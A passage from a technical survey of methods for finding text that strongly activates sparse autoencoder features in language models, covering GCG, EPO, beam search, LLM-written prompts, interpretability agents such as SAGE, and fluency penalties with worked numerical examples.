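Some details are easy to get wrong in code. Cardoso and colleagues minimise the negative of the activation, so in their paper the best tokens have the lowest gradient. Thompson and colleagues describe choosing tokens by the magnitude of the gradient. Taken literally, this would also shortlist the tokens estimated to lower the activation most, so the ranking has to include the sign. They also describe choosing the next prompt only from the new candidates, so the activation can fall from one round to the next. An implementation should therefore store the best prompt found so far.

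The shortlist contains 5,120 of the roughly 2.6 million possible swaps, or 0.2%. If each of the six prompts gets its own 32 candidates per round, a full run of 50 rounds tests 9,600 prompts. Suppose a feature fires on only one token, which has to come last and is on the shortlist for the last position in every round. Each candidate then has a 1 in 5,120 chance of putting the token there. Over the full run, the chance of finding it is about 27% for a single prompt and about 85% for at least one of the six. Drawing replacements from the whole vocabulary would reduce the chance for six prompts to about 0.4%. But GCG cannot find the token if it never makes the shortlist.

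The best size for the shortlist is uncertain. Thompson and colleagues used 512 tokens for feature visualisation but 32 for adversarial attacks. In their experience, a shorter list makes the search converge faster but produces much less fluent prompts. They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it during the run, though they did not test any of their settings systematically.

Most of the computing time goes into running the candidates. Cardoso and colleagues report about 80 seconds per run on one Nvidia A40 graphics card. EPO extends GCG with a fluency penalty and a population of prompts. Thompson and colleagues needed about 200 seconds for 300 rounds of EPO on the larger Pythia 12B, using a similar card. For a feature in an early layer, plain GCG can stop each forward pass at that layer, which avoids most of the computation. A fluency penalty requires the model's final predictions,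 so EPO has to run every layer.

The loop works for any target with a usable gradient. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that make a model less sycophantic. They selected the features whose mean activation differed most between sycophantic and other examples. They summed their encoder directions, weighted by the differences, and searched for eight-token prompts whose residual vector points away from the sum. Their target divides by the length of the residual vector, so a prompt can't score better just by making the vector longer.

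### How good the estimate is

GCG relies on the assumption that tokens with high gradient estimates are more likely to raise the activation. Cardoso and colleagues tested this on 50 features from all the layers they had studied in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they took the most and least successful of the six prompts from an earlier GCG run and returned to the intermediate texts that had led to each. From these texts they generated 128 new single-token swaps, half from a gradient shortlist, now 1,024 tokens long, and half from the model's predictions for the token at that position. They then checked how highly the gradient had ranked the swaps that raised the activation.

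Swapping in a token from near the top of the gradient shortlist was hardly more likely to help than swapping in one from near the bottom, but the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Most improvements were small, though a top-ranked token occasionally produced a very large one.

The gradient still carries some information about which tokens to try, though it does not order the best of them reliably. All of these candidates already ranked among the best 1,024 of 256,128 tokens, or the top 0.4%, so an even spread of improvements within the list is weak evidence of how the list compares with the rest of the vocabulary. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked tokens produced more of the improvements.

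Small improvements may be common at every rank because many tokens in a prompt have little to do with the feature. Replacing one of them will shift the activation slightly up or down, and a large share of these shifts will be improvements, whatever the gradient predicted. Large gains are a better test of the gradient's estimate, and they are more common at the top ranks.

When the swaps came from the model's own predictions, many of the improvements again had high gradient ranks, but a second cluster was at the very bottom of the ranking. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. Part of this cluster may be due to language models predicting punctuation often, which gives it more chances to produce an improvement. Even so, a GCG search with a shortlist of 512 would never have tried these tokens.

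This is a serious problem for features that respond to line breaks, brackets or the layout of a list. If a search for such a feature fails, the shortlist may be the reason. One remedy is to test a fixed set of punctuation and formatting tokens directly. Trying 300 of them at one position takes about as many forward passes as nine rounds of 32 candidates.

Another remedy is to choose some candidates without the gradient. In *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization*, the source of the GPT-2 and Gemma 1 experiments described earlier, Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024) draw replacement tokens from the model's predictions. They normally allow only tokens on the gradient shortlist, but drop this restriction in 20% of cases. Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, also mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps sampled from the model.

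### Why a straight line is a poor guide to a jump

The gradient gives the slope of the target at the current token, and the estimate assumes that this slope stays the same all the way to the new one. Write d for the difference between the two embeddings, E_b − E_a. The actual change is then

g_p · d + ½ dᵀHd + further terms

where the matrix H describes how the gradient itself changes as the embedding moves. The estimate keeps only g_p · d. In the invented example, the omitted part is minus the square of the move in the first coordinate. This is −16 for B, which is four units away in that coordinate, and −1 for C, which is one unit away.

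If a token's embedding were twice as far away in the same direction, the estimate would double, but the omitted second-order term, ½ dᵀHd, would quadruple. Tokens with distant embeddings can therefore have both the highest estimates and the largest errors. Choosing the top few hundred of 256,128 uncertain estimates makes this worse, because it favours tokens whose effect the gradient has overestimated.

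Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues (2021), in *Oops I Took A Gradient*, worked out what such errors can cost in a related problem. They use the same estimate to draw random samples from a probability distribution over discrete variables, by proposing changes that should raise the probability. They prove that each step is at least c times as efficient as one that uses exact values, where

c = exp(−½ L D²)

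Here D is the length of the largest allowed jump, and L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change. For a simple grid of on-off variables with weak links between neighbours, L is at most 0.8 and D is 1, so c is 0.67. If L were ten times larger, c would be about 0.02. The theorem is about sampling and can't be used to predict how well GCG will do. But the same two quantities determine how large the error in a linear estimate can be, and L can be very large in a deep transformer.

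The estimate can also miss a good token because of how attention works. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, using a softmax over scores. Suppose a head currently gives some position a weight of 0.001, and a certain token there would raise its score by 8. The slope of the softmax is 0.001 × 0.999, so the linear estimate of the change in weight is about 0.008, but the weight would actually rise to about 0.75. A feature that depends on this head would respond strongly to the token, but the gradient barely reflects this. The same can happen with a feature for repeated phrases if the relevant head stays inactive until the phrase repeats.

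Thompson and colleagues suggest improving the estimate by averaging the gradients at several neighbouring prompts instead of using only the current one. In the invented example, the average of the gradients at A, B, C and D is (1, 1). The estimate for B falls from 12 to 4 and the estimate for C from 5 to 3, so B still ranks first, but its lead shrinks from 7 to 1. Averaging takes an extra backward pass for every neighbour, and that time could be spent running more candidates.

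## Searching without gradients

A gradient-free search runs a text through the model, reads the feature's activation, and uses the result to decide what to try next. This helps when a backward pass doesn't fit in the graphics card's memory, since backpropagation has to keep intermediate results from every layer it passes through. In Graham and colleagues' experiments, the backward pass took up most of EPO's time and memory. Gradient-free search also helps when the model runs on someone else's computer. Neuronpedia has an interface that returns feature activations for a given text, which is all that some of the methods below need.

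The simplest gradient-free search tries every token in a fixed template. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) does this with templates such as "The" followed by the token. For Gemma this takes 256,128 forward passes, each over only two or three tokens. If a feature fires on a single token regardless of what comes before it, the scan will find that token, whereas GCG may never shortlist it. Features that need several words of context require a search that builds longer text.

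### Beam search

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right. Cardoso and colleagues took their version from BEAST, a 2024 method for attacking chat models, and reduced it to a short loop:

1. Keep a set of k₁ prompts, called the beam.
2. For each prompt, sample k₂ likely next tokens from the model's own predictions and append each of them to a copy of the prompt.
3. Run all k₁ × k₂ candidates and read the feature's activation at the last token.
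4. Keep the k₁ candidates with the highest activation, and go back to step 2 until the prompts are long enough.

They ran a beam search with 128 prompts, 32 continuations of each, and ten steps, one for each token of the final prompt. That gives 4,096 candidates per step and about 41,000 per run, roughly four times as many as in their GCG runs.

Each forward pass gives both the feature's activation on the current prompt and the predictions for the next token. Appending a token leaves the residual stream at earlier positions unchanged, so an implementation can save computation by storing the results for those positions and processing only the new token. If the feature is in an early layer, only the 128 prompts that survive a step have to run through the remaining layers, because only they need predictions.

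The method rarely finds tokens to which the model gives a very low probability. Suppose a feature fires on only one token, and the model gives that token a probability of 0.1% after every prompt in the beam. With 4,096 draws, the chance of sampling it at least once in a step is about 98%. If the probability is one in a million, the chance is about 0.4% per step and 4% over the whole run. These figures assume sampling from the full distribution. BEAST samples only from a fixed number of the most likely tokens, which would rule out such a rare token.

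Beam search also has trouble with features that fire only on a phrase. For example, a feature might fire on "York" after "New" but on neither word alone. The prompt "New" then scores zero, like thousands of other one-token prompts, so it stays in the beam only by chance. If it does stay, the next step will almost certainly sample "York". A wide beam makes "New" more likely to stay, as does scoring by pre-activation if "New" already moves the residual stream a little towards the encoder direction.

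### Inserting tokens in the middle

A feature that fires on only one word causes a different problem, which produces the prompt "foo foo foo" in the earlier example. To see why the search gets stuck, suppose the feature's activation is 10 on "foo" alone, 12 on "word foo" and 15 on "the word foo", always at the last token, and zero on everything else.

Appending can only repeat "foo", and if the repetition adds nothing, the score stays at 10. The search could reach "the word foo" by appending only if it kept "the" and "the word", which both score zero, ahead of prompts that score 10. Scoring each prompt by its highest activation at any token, instead of its activation at the last token, doesn't solve this, because tokens after "foo" cannot raise the activation at "foo".

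ADAPT avoids this by inserting tokens within the prompt. During the opening beam search, it picks a random position in a prompt, samples a token from the model's predictions for that position, and inserts it there, shifting the rest of the prompt to the right. One insertion can turn "foo" into "word foo", and a second can turn that into "the word foo". Each insertion raises the activation, so a search that always keeps the best candidate will find both prompts. Some prompts still have fewer than ten tokens after the opening stage, and ADAPT keeps inserting tokens into them in later rounds that use the model's predictions.

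The model predicts each token only from what comes before it, so an inserted token may fit badly with what comes after. In "the word foo", both "first" and "company" are likely tokens after "the". Inserting "first" works, but inserting "company" gives "the company word foo". Inserting a token also takes more computation than appending one, because it changes the residual stream at every later position.

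Deletion, the counterpart of insertion, removes tokens that contribute nothing and makes room for others. In Cardoso and colleagues' comparison, EPO used insertion and deletion 15% of the time each, with prompts of 8 to 15 tokens.

### Swaps sampled from the model's predictions

The same predictions can supply replacements for existing tokens. Sampling favours tokens that fit the preceding words, but they may have nothing to do with the feature, because the search uses the feature only to score the candidates. Gradient-based swaps instead favour tokens that should raise the activation, even if they make no sense in the text.

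Most sampled swaps will therefore do little to raise the activation, but they need no backward pass and often include punctuation and formatting tokens whose effect the gradient underestimates. In each round, ADAPT uses either sampled or gradient-based swaps, with equal probability. Because sampled swaps are faster, it uses a population of 20 prompts in those rounds and 10 in gradient rounds.

Temperature and top-p control which tokens the search samples. As in the Gumbel-softmax, a low temperature concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens and a high one evens it out. Top-p sorts the tokens by probability, keeps them from the top until their total reaches p, and discards the rest. Suppose that after "The vet examined the", the model considers only four tokens:

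| Token | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| cat | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| horse | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| parrot | 0.02 | under 0.01 | 0.08 | 0 |

At a temperature of 0.5, about 25 of 32 samples would be "dog", so most candidates would be duplicates. A temperature of 2 makes the samples more varied and an unusual trigger easier to find, but the text becomes less natural. In a real vocabulary, hundreds of thousands of very unlikely tokens can together take up a good part of the probability. A high temperature increases their share, and top-p sampling removes them.

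Cardoso and colleagues used a top-p of 0.95 when they compared sampled swaps with gradient-based ones. This can be too strict where the model is confident. If the model gives "Exchange" a probability of 96% after "New York Stock", a top-p of 0.95 leaves "Exchange" as the only option, so the search can never change that token. Searches for features with rare or odd triggers should use a higher top-p or draw some candidates from the whole vocabulary.

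### A language model as the author

A capable language model can write whole sentences for the feature, which avoids building text token by token. Graham and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o Neuronpedia's description of the feature and the top dataset examples in order of activation, then asking for one or two sentences that would activate the feature as strongly as possible. They told it to look for common themes and jargon, match the tone of the examples and reuse their key concepts. GPT-4o received no feedback on how strongly its sentences activated the feature.

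GPT-4o scored higher than the dataset examples on only 17% of features (95% confidence interval 9% to 26%), partly because some descriptions were wrong. For example, one feature fires mostly on the number "1", but Neuronpedia's description of it was misleading. GPT-4o followed the description and missed the trigger, while the EPO-based methods found it.

The comparison was also hard for GPT-4o. It wrote about six texts per feature, which were compared with the strongest passages from a large corpus. Graham and colleagues also counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Cross-entropy measures how improbable a text is, per token, under a language model, so the lower limit excludes very predictable text. More than half of GPT-4o's texts fell outside the range, probably because most were too predictable, and 27 of the 102 features had no valid GPT-4o text. GPT-4o's average score,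 where 1 equals the dataset maximum, was 0.45 within the range and 0.68 over all its texts.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better when they have a good description. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, had GPT-5.4 mini write ten sentences from a feature's description alone. A sentence counted as a success if it reached at least half of the highest activation on Neuronpedia. They tested 300 features in each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B, with descriptions from four sources:

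| Who wrote the description | Successes, layer 20 | Successes, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5 | 38.9% | 49.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 49.4% |
| He and colleagues' trained model | 46.1% | 54.5% |

GPT-5.4 mini wrote the sentences in every case, so the differences come from the descriptions. Replacing a weak description with a better one roughly doubled the success rate, but about half the sentences still failed with the best descriptions. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 17%, because sentences in this test only had to reach half the dataset maximum to succeed.

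Individual texts can activate a feature well above its dataset maximum. For a feature that responds to the programming language Dart, the highest activation on Neuronpedia was 80.6, while a sentence containing several names from Dart's libraries reached 135.5. He and colleagues present this as a selected example and do not report how often it happens.

They used activations to train their own model to write descriptions. They first trained it to reproduce Neuronpedia's descriptions, with the feature's decoder direction as an input. The model then wrote six candidate descriptions for each new feature, and another language model wrote four texts from each description. A description's score was the feature's highest activation on its four texts. Two rounds of further training taught the model to prefer higher-scoring descriptions.

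For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage of training produced the description "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the ten test sentences succeeded. After the last round, the description mentioned shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and whether ships were cancelled or what became of them. All ten sentences then succeeded.

### Agents that read the activation

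A language model can also use activations while it is working on a feature. EPO-Assist, for example, shows GPT-4o the current prompts and their ranking during a gradient-based search. Agents for interpreting features write a text to test an explanation, read the activation, and revise the explanation if the result doesn't fit.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built such an agent out of several GPT-5 instances with different roles. It gets the ten top examples from Neuronpedia and proposes four explanations. For each one it writes a text that should activate the feature and runs it through the model. Depending on the activation, it then does one of four things:

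- It accepts the explanation if the activation is as strong as predicted.
- It rejects the explanation if repeated tests fail.
- It refines the explanation if the result fits only partly, and writes a new test for the new version.
- If the result contradicts the prediction, it can keep the explanation for now and try a different text to find out why. Han and colleagues call this "refute", although the explanation survives.

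The loop ends when the agent has accepted or rejected every explanation, or when it runs out of turns. A final review can lead to more tests before the agent combines the accepted explanations. If several unrelated explanations remain, the agent reports that the feature responds to more than one pattern.

Neuronpedia described one feature in Qwen3 4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agent tested "won't" and "don't", and neither activated the feature. It concluded that the feature responds to the ending of "can't". For a Gemma feature about locks in multithreaded code, the agent tried "He turned the lock on the door". The feature did not activate, so the agent could exclude ordinary uses of the word.

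Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's one-step method, using GPT-5 for both. They measured generation, the share of new sentences written from an explanation that reach half the highest activation among the top examples. They also measured prediction, the correlation between the activations a language model predicts from the explanation and the real ones on other text. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

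| Layer | Generation, one step | Generation, SAGE | Prediction, one step | Prediction, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 11 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Each row is based on only ten features, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. But generation also improved at all four layers of both other models they tried. Prediction improved much less, which makes sense because the agent's tests are nearly the same task as the generation measure. Both involve writing a text from the explanation and checking whether it activates the feature. On a measure that also counts near misses, Liu and colleagues' newer agent, DAFI, scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE.

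Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, split the work between two agents. One of them, FeatureFinder, starts from a pattern and looks for features that respond to it, which is the reverse of the usual task. For example, given prompts in Spanish and other languages, it records every feature's activation on every prompt and uses a statistical test to find features that are more active on the Spanish ones. It then drops those with small differences, and a language model screens the rest. For the Romance languages, 18 of 2,453 candidates passed the screening. FeatureFinder is useful to someone who wants to run a search but doesn't yet know which feature to target.

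FeatureExplainer then explains what a chosen feature responds to. It tests each explanation by writing 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the explanation on seven measures, including the difference in activation between the two groups, and revises it based on the weakest scores. In one case, the original explanation was knowledge and understanding in discussions of technology, but its two groups of texts did not differ in activation. The revised explanation was informal French in discussions of technology, and its two groups differed by about 2.5 standard deviations.

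Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Each feature had one original explanation and four revised ones, so if all five were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and with GPT-4o mini the original ranked first nearly twice as often as expected by chance. Revision can correct a bad explanation, as in the French example, but these results don't show that it usually helps.

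The agents are cheap enough to try on a handful of features. With GPT-4o mini, FeatureExplainer made 13 calls per feature, took about three minutes and cost $0.006. A one-step explanation took seven seconds and cost $0.0002. SAGE uses almost 800,000 tokens per feature by Liu and colleagues' count, compared with about 17,000 for FeatureExplainer.

### Finding a maximum or testing an explanation

These agents write text and read activations, as a search does, but their goal is to test an explanation rather than to find the text with the highest activation. A search discards a text that scores zero, but for these agents a zero can be the most informative result. The zeros for "won't" and "don't" narrowed the explanation to "can't".

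The two aims lead to different choices about what to write next. Suppose "I can't believe it" strongly activates a feature. A search would keep "can't" and change the other words to raise the activation, while a test would change "can't" to "won't" and leave the rest alone. In their search, Graham and colleagues told GPT-4o to reuse what the top examples had in common. In their test, Han and colleagues required at least one hypothesis about what does not activate the feature.

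Success on Han and colleagues' generation measure also differs from success in a search for the maximum. If every sentence written from an explanation reaches only 60% of the dataset maximum, the explanation still gets a perfect score. Han and colleagues do not report the highest activations their agent reached, so we can't tell from their results how well it would do as a search method.

Rewarding high activation can make explanations worse in some respects. He and colleagues varied the number of candidate descriptions per feature in training from two to ten. With more candidates, the chosen descriptions led to more successful sentences but were worse at describing how the feature affects the model's output. The researchers suspect that selecting for the highest activation favours narrow descriptions built around specific trigger words.

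Someone who needs both a strongly activating text and an explanation of the feature can save every text the agent writes, along with its activation. The texts with the highest activations are good starting points for token swaps, which can test small wording changes that a language model would be unlikely to write.

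## Keeping the text readable

GCG usually returns gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues describe its prompts as mixtures of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments. A fluency penalty makes the prompts easier to read but lowers the activation somewhat, and researchers disagree about whether it makes the feature easier to understand.

### Where the gibberish comes from

Readable text makes up a tiny share of all possible prompts. Pythia 12B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵⁶ prompts of 12 tokens. Thompson and colleagues measured the model's mean cross-entropy on 12-token passages from the Pile, its training corpus, and got 3.7 per token, which is equivalent to choosing among e^3.7, or about 40, equally likely tokens. Twelve such choices give about 10¹⁹ texts, so there are about 10³⁷ other prompts for every ordinary text, and the activation score has no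 term that rewards ordinary text.

Some of the gibberish may have no effect. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that make Pythia 6.9B produce a particular sentence. They then deleted tokens one by one as long as the model still produced it. This shortened 73% of their 208 prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Among the tokens that remained, the last was almost impossible to replace. Some earlier ones were keywords that only a few related tokens could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Others were fillers that couldn't be deleted but could be replaced by hundreds of unrelated tokens.

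Activating a feature is less strict than producing an exact sentence, so the proportions may differ for features. But a feature search also has to fill a fixed number of positions. If the feature depends on three tokens out of ten, the other seven can be almost anything, and the search picks a meaningless token that raises the activation by 0.01 over a sensible one that doesn't.

### The penalised objective

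The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the prompt's mean cross-entropy from its activation:

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ H(t)

H(t) = −(1/n) [ln p(t_1) + ln p(t_2 | t_1) + … + ln p(t_n | t_1, …, t_{n−1})]

Here f(t) is the activation, and each p is the probability that a language model assigns to a token given the ones before it. The weight λ sets how much activation the search gives up for more probable text. Papers often report perplexity, which equals e^H, instead of the cross-entropy H. A cross-entropy of 3.7 is a perplexity of about 40.

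A token with a probability of 1% contributes 4.6 to the sum in H, and a token with a probability of one in a million contributes 13.8. Replacing the likelier token with the rarer one in a 12-token prompt therefore raises the mean by about 0.77. With λ = 1, the swap is worthwhile only if it raises the activation by more than that. The full increase in the mean is often larger, because an odd token can also make the tokens after it less predictable.

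Thompson and colleagues published a set of prompts that shows how λ changes the winner. Their target was a neuron in an early layer of Pythia 12B, not a sparse autoencoder feature, but the arithmetic is the same. One prompt, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", has an activation of 2.59 and a perplexity of 82, which is a cross-entropy of 4.40. Another begins "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours" and has an activation of 6.71 and a perplexity of 156,520, a cross-entropy of 11.96. Their scores are:

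| λ | "HRC) and other…" | "OPLE COURT)…" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.59 − 0.44 = 2.15 | 6.71 − 1.20 = 5.51 |
| 1 | 2.59 − 4.40 = −1.81 | 6.71 − 11.96 = −5.25 |

The gibberish scores higher than the more readable prompt at λ = 0.1 but lower at λ = 1. The two tie where the gibberish's extra activation equals its extra penalty, at λ = (6.71 − 2.59) / (11.96 − 4.40), or about 0.55.

With more prompts to choose from, neither of these two would win at 0.55. Thompson and colleagues list eight prompts for this neuron, and each of them has the highest score for some range of λ:

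| Activation | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Highest score when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 42 | 3.75 | above 4.1 |
| 2.54 | 79 | 4.37 | 1.6 to 4.1 |
| 2.59 | 82 | 4.40 | 1.15 to 1.6 |
| 3.93 | 263 | 5.57 | 1.06 to 1.15 |
| 4.71 | 549 | 6.31 | 0.89 to 1.06 |
| 5.89 | 2,057 | 7.63 | 0.21 to 0.89 |
| 6.22 | 9,698 | 9.18 | 0.18 to 0.21 |
| 6.71 | 156,520 | 11.96 | below 0.18 |

A λ of 5 would have returned a prompt that doesn't activate the neuron at all. The boundaries in the last column scale with the neuron's activations, so they don't apply to other targets.

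### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

EPO avoids the choice of λ by searching with several values at once. Thompson and colleagues used eight, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale: 0.1, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.4, 2.7, 5.2 and 10. The population has one place for each value. A round works as follows:

1. Run the eight current prompts through the model. For each one, backpropagate its penalised objective, with its own λ, to the one-hot vectors.
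2. Create 32 variants of each prompt by swapping single tokens from its gradient shortlists, as in GCG. This gives 256 candidates.
3. Run all the candidates and record the activation and cross-entropy of each.
4. For each λ, pick the candidate with the highest L_λ from the whole pool of 256. These picks form the next population.

The search starts from random tokens and partly restarts every 30 rounds.

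All eight places are filled from the same pool of candidates, so a candidate produced from the prompt in one place can fill another. For example, the prompt with λ = 2.7 may produce a candidate that is slightly less fluent than its parent but activates the neuron much more. That candidate may be rejected for λ = 2.7 but selected for λ = 0.72.

One candidate can also win several places. If the eight prompts in the table were the whole pool, the prompt with an activation of 5.89 would win the places for both λ = 0.37 and λ = 0.72, and the first prompt in the table would win those for both λ = 5.2 and λ = 10. The prompts at 3.93 and 4.71 would drop out. Thompson and colleagues tried requiring a different candidate in each place, but the results were substantially worse. They don't say why, but the rule would fill some places with a candidate that scores worse on the place's objective than one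 already in the pool.

A drawback of sharing is that, as Cardoso and colleagues observe, the population quickly converges on minor variations of a single prompt. The published prompts show signs of this, since five of the eight begin with "HRC) and other discoursing".

EPO returns a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts it found that no other prompt it found beats on both activation and fluency. Thompson and colleagues prefer this to a single answer because the right λ depends on the feature and on how much oddity the reader will tolerate, neither of which is known before the run. The reader can start at the fluent end and see how the text changes as activation rises. For the neuron above, the ending "members held a meeting" does not activate it, while "organizations. In Chap" raises its activation to 2.54 with little loss of fluency.

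Selecting by L_λ can miss part of the frontier. Suppose three prompts have cross-entropies of 4, 5 and 6 and activations of 2, 3 and 6. All three are on the frontier because none is better than another on both measures. But the middle prompt scores higher than the most fluent one only if λ is below 1, and higher than the most active one only if λ is above 3, so no value of λ selects it. Saving every candidate with its two scores and computing the frontier at the end recovers prompts like this.

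Thompson and colleagues measured how much keeping text readable reduces its alignment with random directions in the residual stream. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO found text that aligned with the directions better than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile. When they counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, about two standard deviations above the Pile's average, the best text from the Pile aligned slightly better.

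The model that scores fluency can be different from the one that contains the feature, as long as both use the same tokens, so that their gradients refer to the same one-hot vectors. Thompson and colleagues found that using larger scoring models made the prompts easier to understand but took more computation.

### Rewriting prompts with a second model

EPO changes one token at a time, but making a phrase fluent often takes several changes at once. Graham and colleagues therefore built two variants in which another model periodically rewrites the prompts.

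Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation, and has it write new ones. GPT-4o gets no description of the feature. It is instructed to include some purely grammatical paraphrases of the top prompts, keep at least one candidate very close to the best, and vary the others to reflect different guesses about what activates the feature. The new prompts are added to the population, and the gradient-based search continues.

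Graham and colleagues compared GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini as assistants on a different task, in which the search edits one sentence of a short story to make a chosen word a more likely continuation. The smaller model produced more fluent text, with a mean cross-entropy of 5.4 against 8.5, but increased the chosen word's likelihood slightly less. It prioritized fluency, while GPT-4o stayed closer to the wording that the gradient search had found.

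EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model. LLaDA learned to fill in randomly masked tokens using the text on both sides of the gap. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting does the following:

1. It freezes the 25% of tokens on which the feature is most active.
2. It freezes each remaining token with a probability of 25%, to preserve some of the sentence's structure.
3. It masks everything else, and LLaDA fills the gaps.

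Graham and colleagues used 36-token prompts for features. They froze an average of 9 tokens based on their activation and about 7 at random, so LLaDA rewrites about 20. Because LLaDA uses context on both sides of a token, it can avoid the mismatch that occurs when a model inserts a token without using the text that follows.

However, the tokens a feature fires on are not always the ones that make it fire. If a feature fires on "York" only after "New", the method will freeze "York" but may let LLaDA replace "New". An implementation should therefore keep the old prompts until it has scored the rewritten ones.

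Both variants reached higher activations than plain EPO on most features. LLaDA adds about 3% to the time of a 150-round run, and GPT-4o adds about 13%. On an Nvidia A6000 graphics card, one round of EPO on Gemma 2 2B took about 1.05 seconds, a LLaDA call 0.55 seconds and a GPT-4o call 6.8 seconds.

### What cross-entropy misses

Text can be predictable and still be bad, most clearly when it is repetitive. Suppose a 12-token prompt repeats a four-token phrase three times. If the first four tokens contribute 8 each, and the model then predicts the repeats so well that their tokens contribute only 0.1 each, the mean is about 2.7, well below the 3.7 of ordinary text. In the 2024 experiments on Gemma, some of the prompts that most strongly activated a feature that fires on "quite" were little more than that word repeated, even though the search included a fluency penalty.

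Graham and colleagues acknowledge that cross-entropy also favours generic sentences and depends on the model that computes it. Their benchmark's upper limit of 9 is generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100. One of the Pythia prompts contains the string "discoursing folkspackage" and would still count as fluent under that limit.

The right cut-off also depends on the length of the text. The first few tokens are hard to predict because they have little context, so short prompts have a higher mean cross-entropy than long ones. The limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used suits 12-token prompts but would be too lenient for 100-token ones.

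To check cross-entropy against human judgement, Graham and colleagues had five people rate 80 sentences from the story task for fluency, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rank correlation between the average rating and negative cross-entropy was 0.94, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The raters also agreed closely with one another.

The correlation is strong, but it is less certain how well cross-entropy orders prompts of similar quality, such as neighbours on a frontier. The 80 sentences came from four methods that differ widely in fluency, so a measure that only separated GPT-4o's sentences from EPO's would already achieve a fairly high correlation. The source of some sentences is also unclear, because Graham and colleagues list EPO-Inpainting as one of the four methods but say elsewhere that they left it out of the story task, which has no activation for each token.

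*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compared perplexity with fluency in another kind of text, written by models that had been pushed towards topics such as carrots or socks through prompts, further training or direct changes to their activations. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between average perplexity and average fluency was 0. A large language model rated the fluency, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with human ones.

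Perplexity was an unreliable measure of fluency. One model repeated "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot", which had low perplexity because it is highly predictable. Another wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer", which is fluent but had high perplexity because it is hard to predict. A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency.

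The two results are compatible because the texts were bad in different ways. Searches like EPO mostly fail by producing jumbled tokens, which cross-entropy detects, while the steered models often repeated themselves. The share of distinct words would be a poor replacement for cross-entropy in a prompt search, since twelve unrelated tokens get a perfect score, but it is a useful second check for repetition. The carrot sentence written twice has 20 words, only 6 of them distinct, so it scores 0.3.

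### Whether fluency helps

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent text is more likely to occur when people use a model, and that it reveals more about the mechanism behind a feature. The point about use is hard to dispute, because someone who wants to know when a feature will fire in practice learns little from a string that nobody would type. Their benchmark does not settle whether fluent text reveals more, because it measures activation and cross-entropy but not how well people understand the feature afterwards.

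In some of the researchers' examples, a search did improve on the existing description of a feature. For one feature, the top dataset examples were mostly about recent celebrities, and searching with the EPO methods showed that famous people from the past activated it more. This is good evidence for searching but little evidence for fluency, because the researchers did not check whether a reader could have learned the same thing from gibberish full of names.

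*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) gives some indirect support for keeping the text readable. It compares prompts that draw facts out of two small models, some written by people and some found by a search. On a scale from 0 to 100, the sets of neurons activated by two prompts of the same kind overlapped by 33 to 66, while the overlap between different kinds was only 13 to 26. If a model processes gibberish differently from ordinary text, a feature's response to gibberish may not carry over to ordinary text. But the human prompts for each fact were paraphrases of one another, so shared words probably account for some of the difference. The study also looked at neurons, not sparse autoencoder features.

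The same three researchers later worked with Rakotonirina on the deletion experiments, whose results partly support the opposite view. Ordinary text also contained tokens that the model didn't need, and the researchers concluded that gibberish prompts work because of how language models process text in general. People could also identify many of the important tokens in the gibberish, at least when they saw the sentence it produced.

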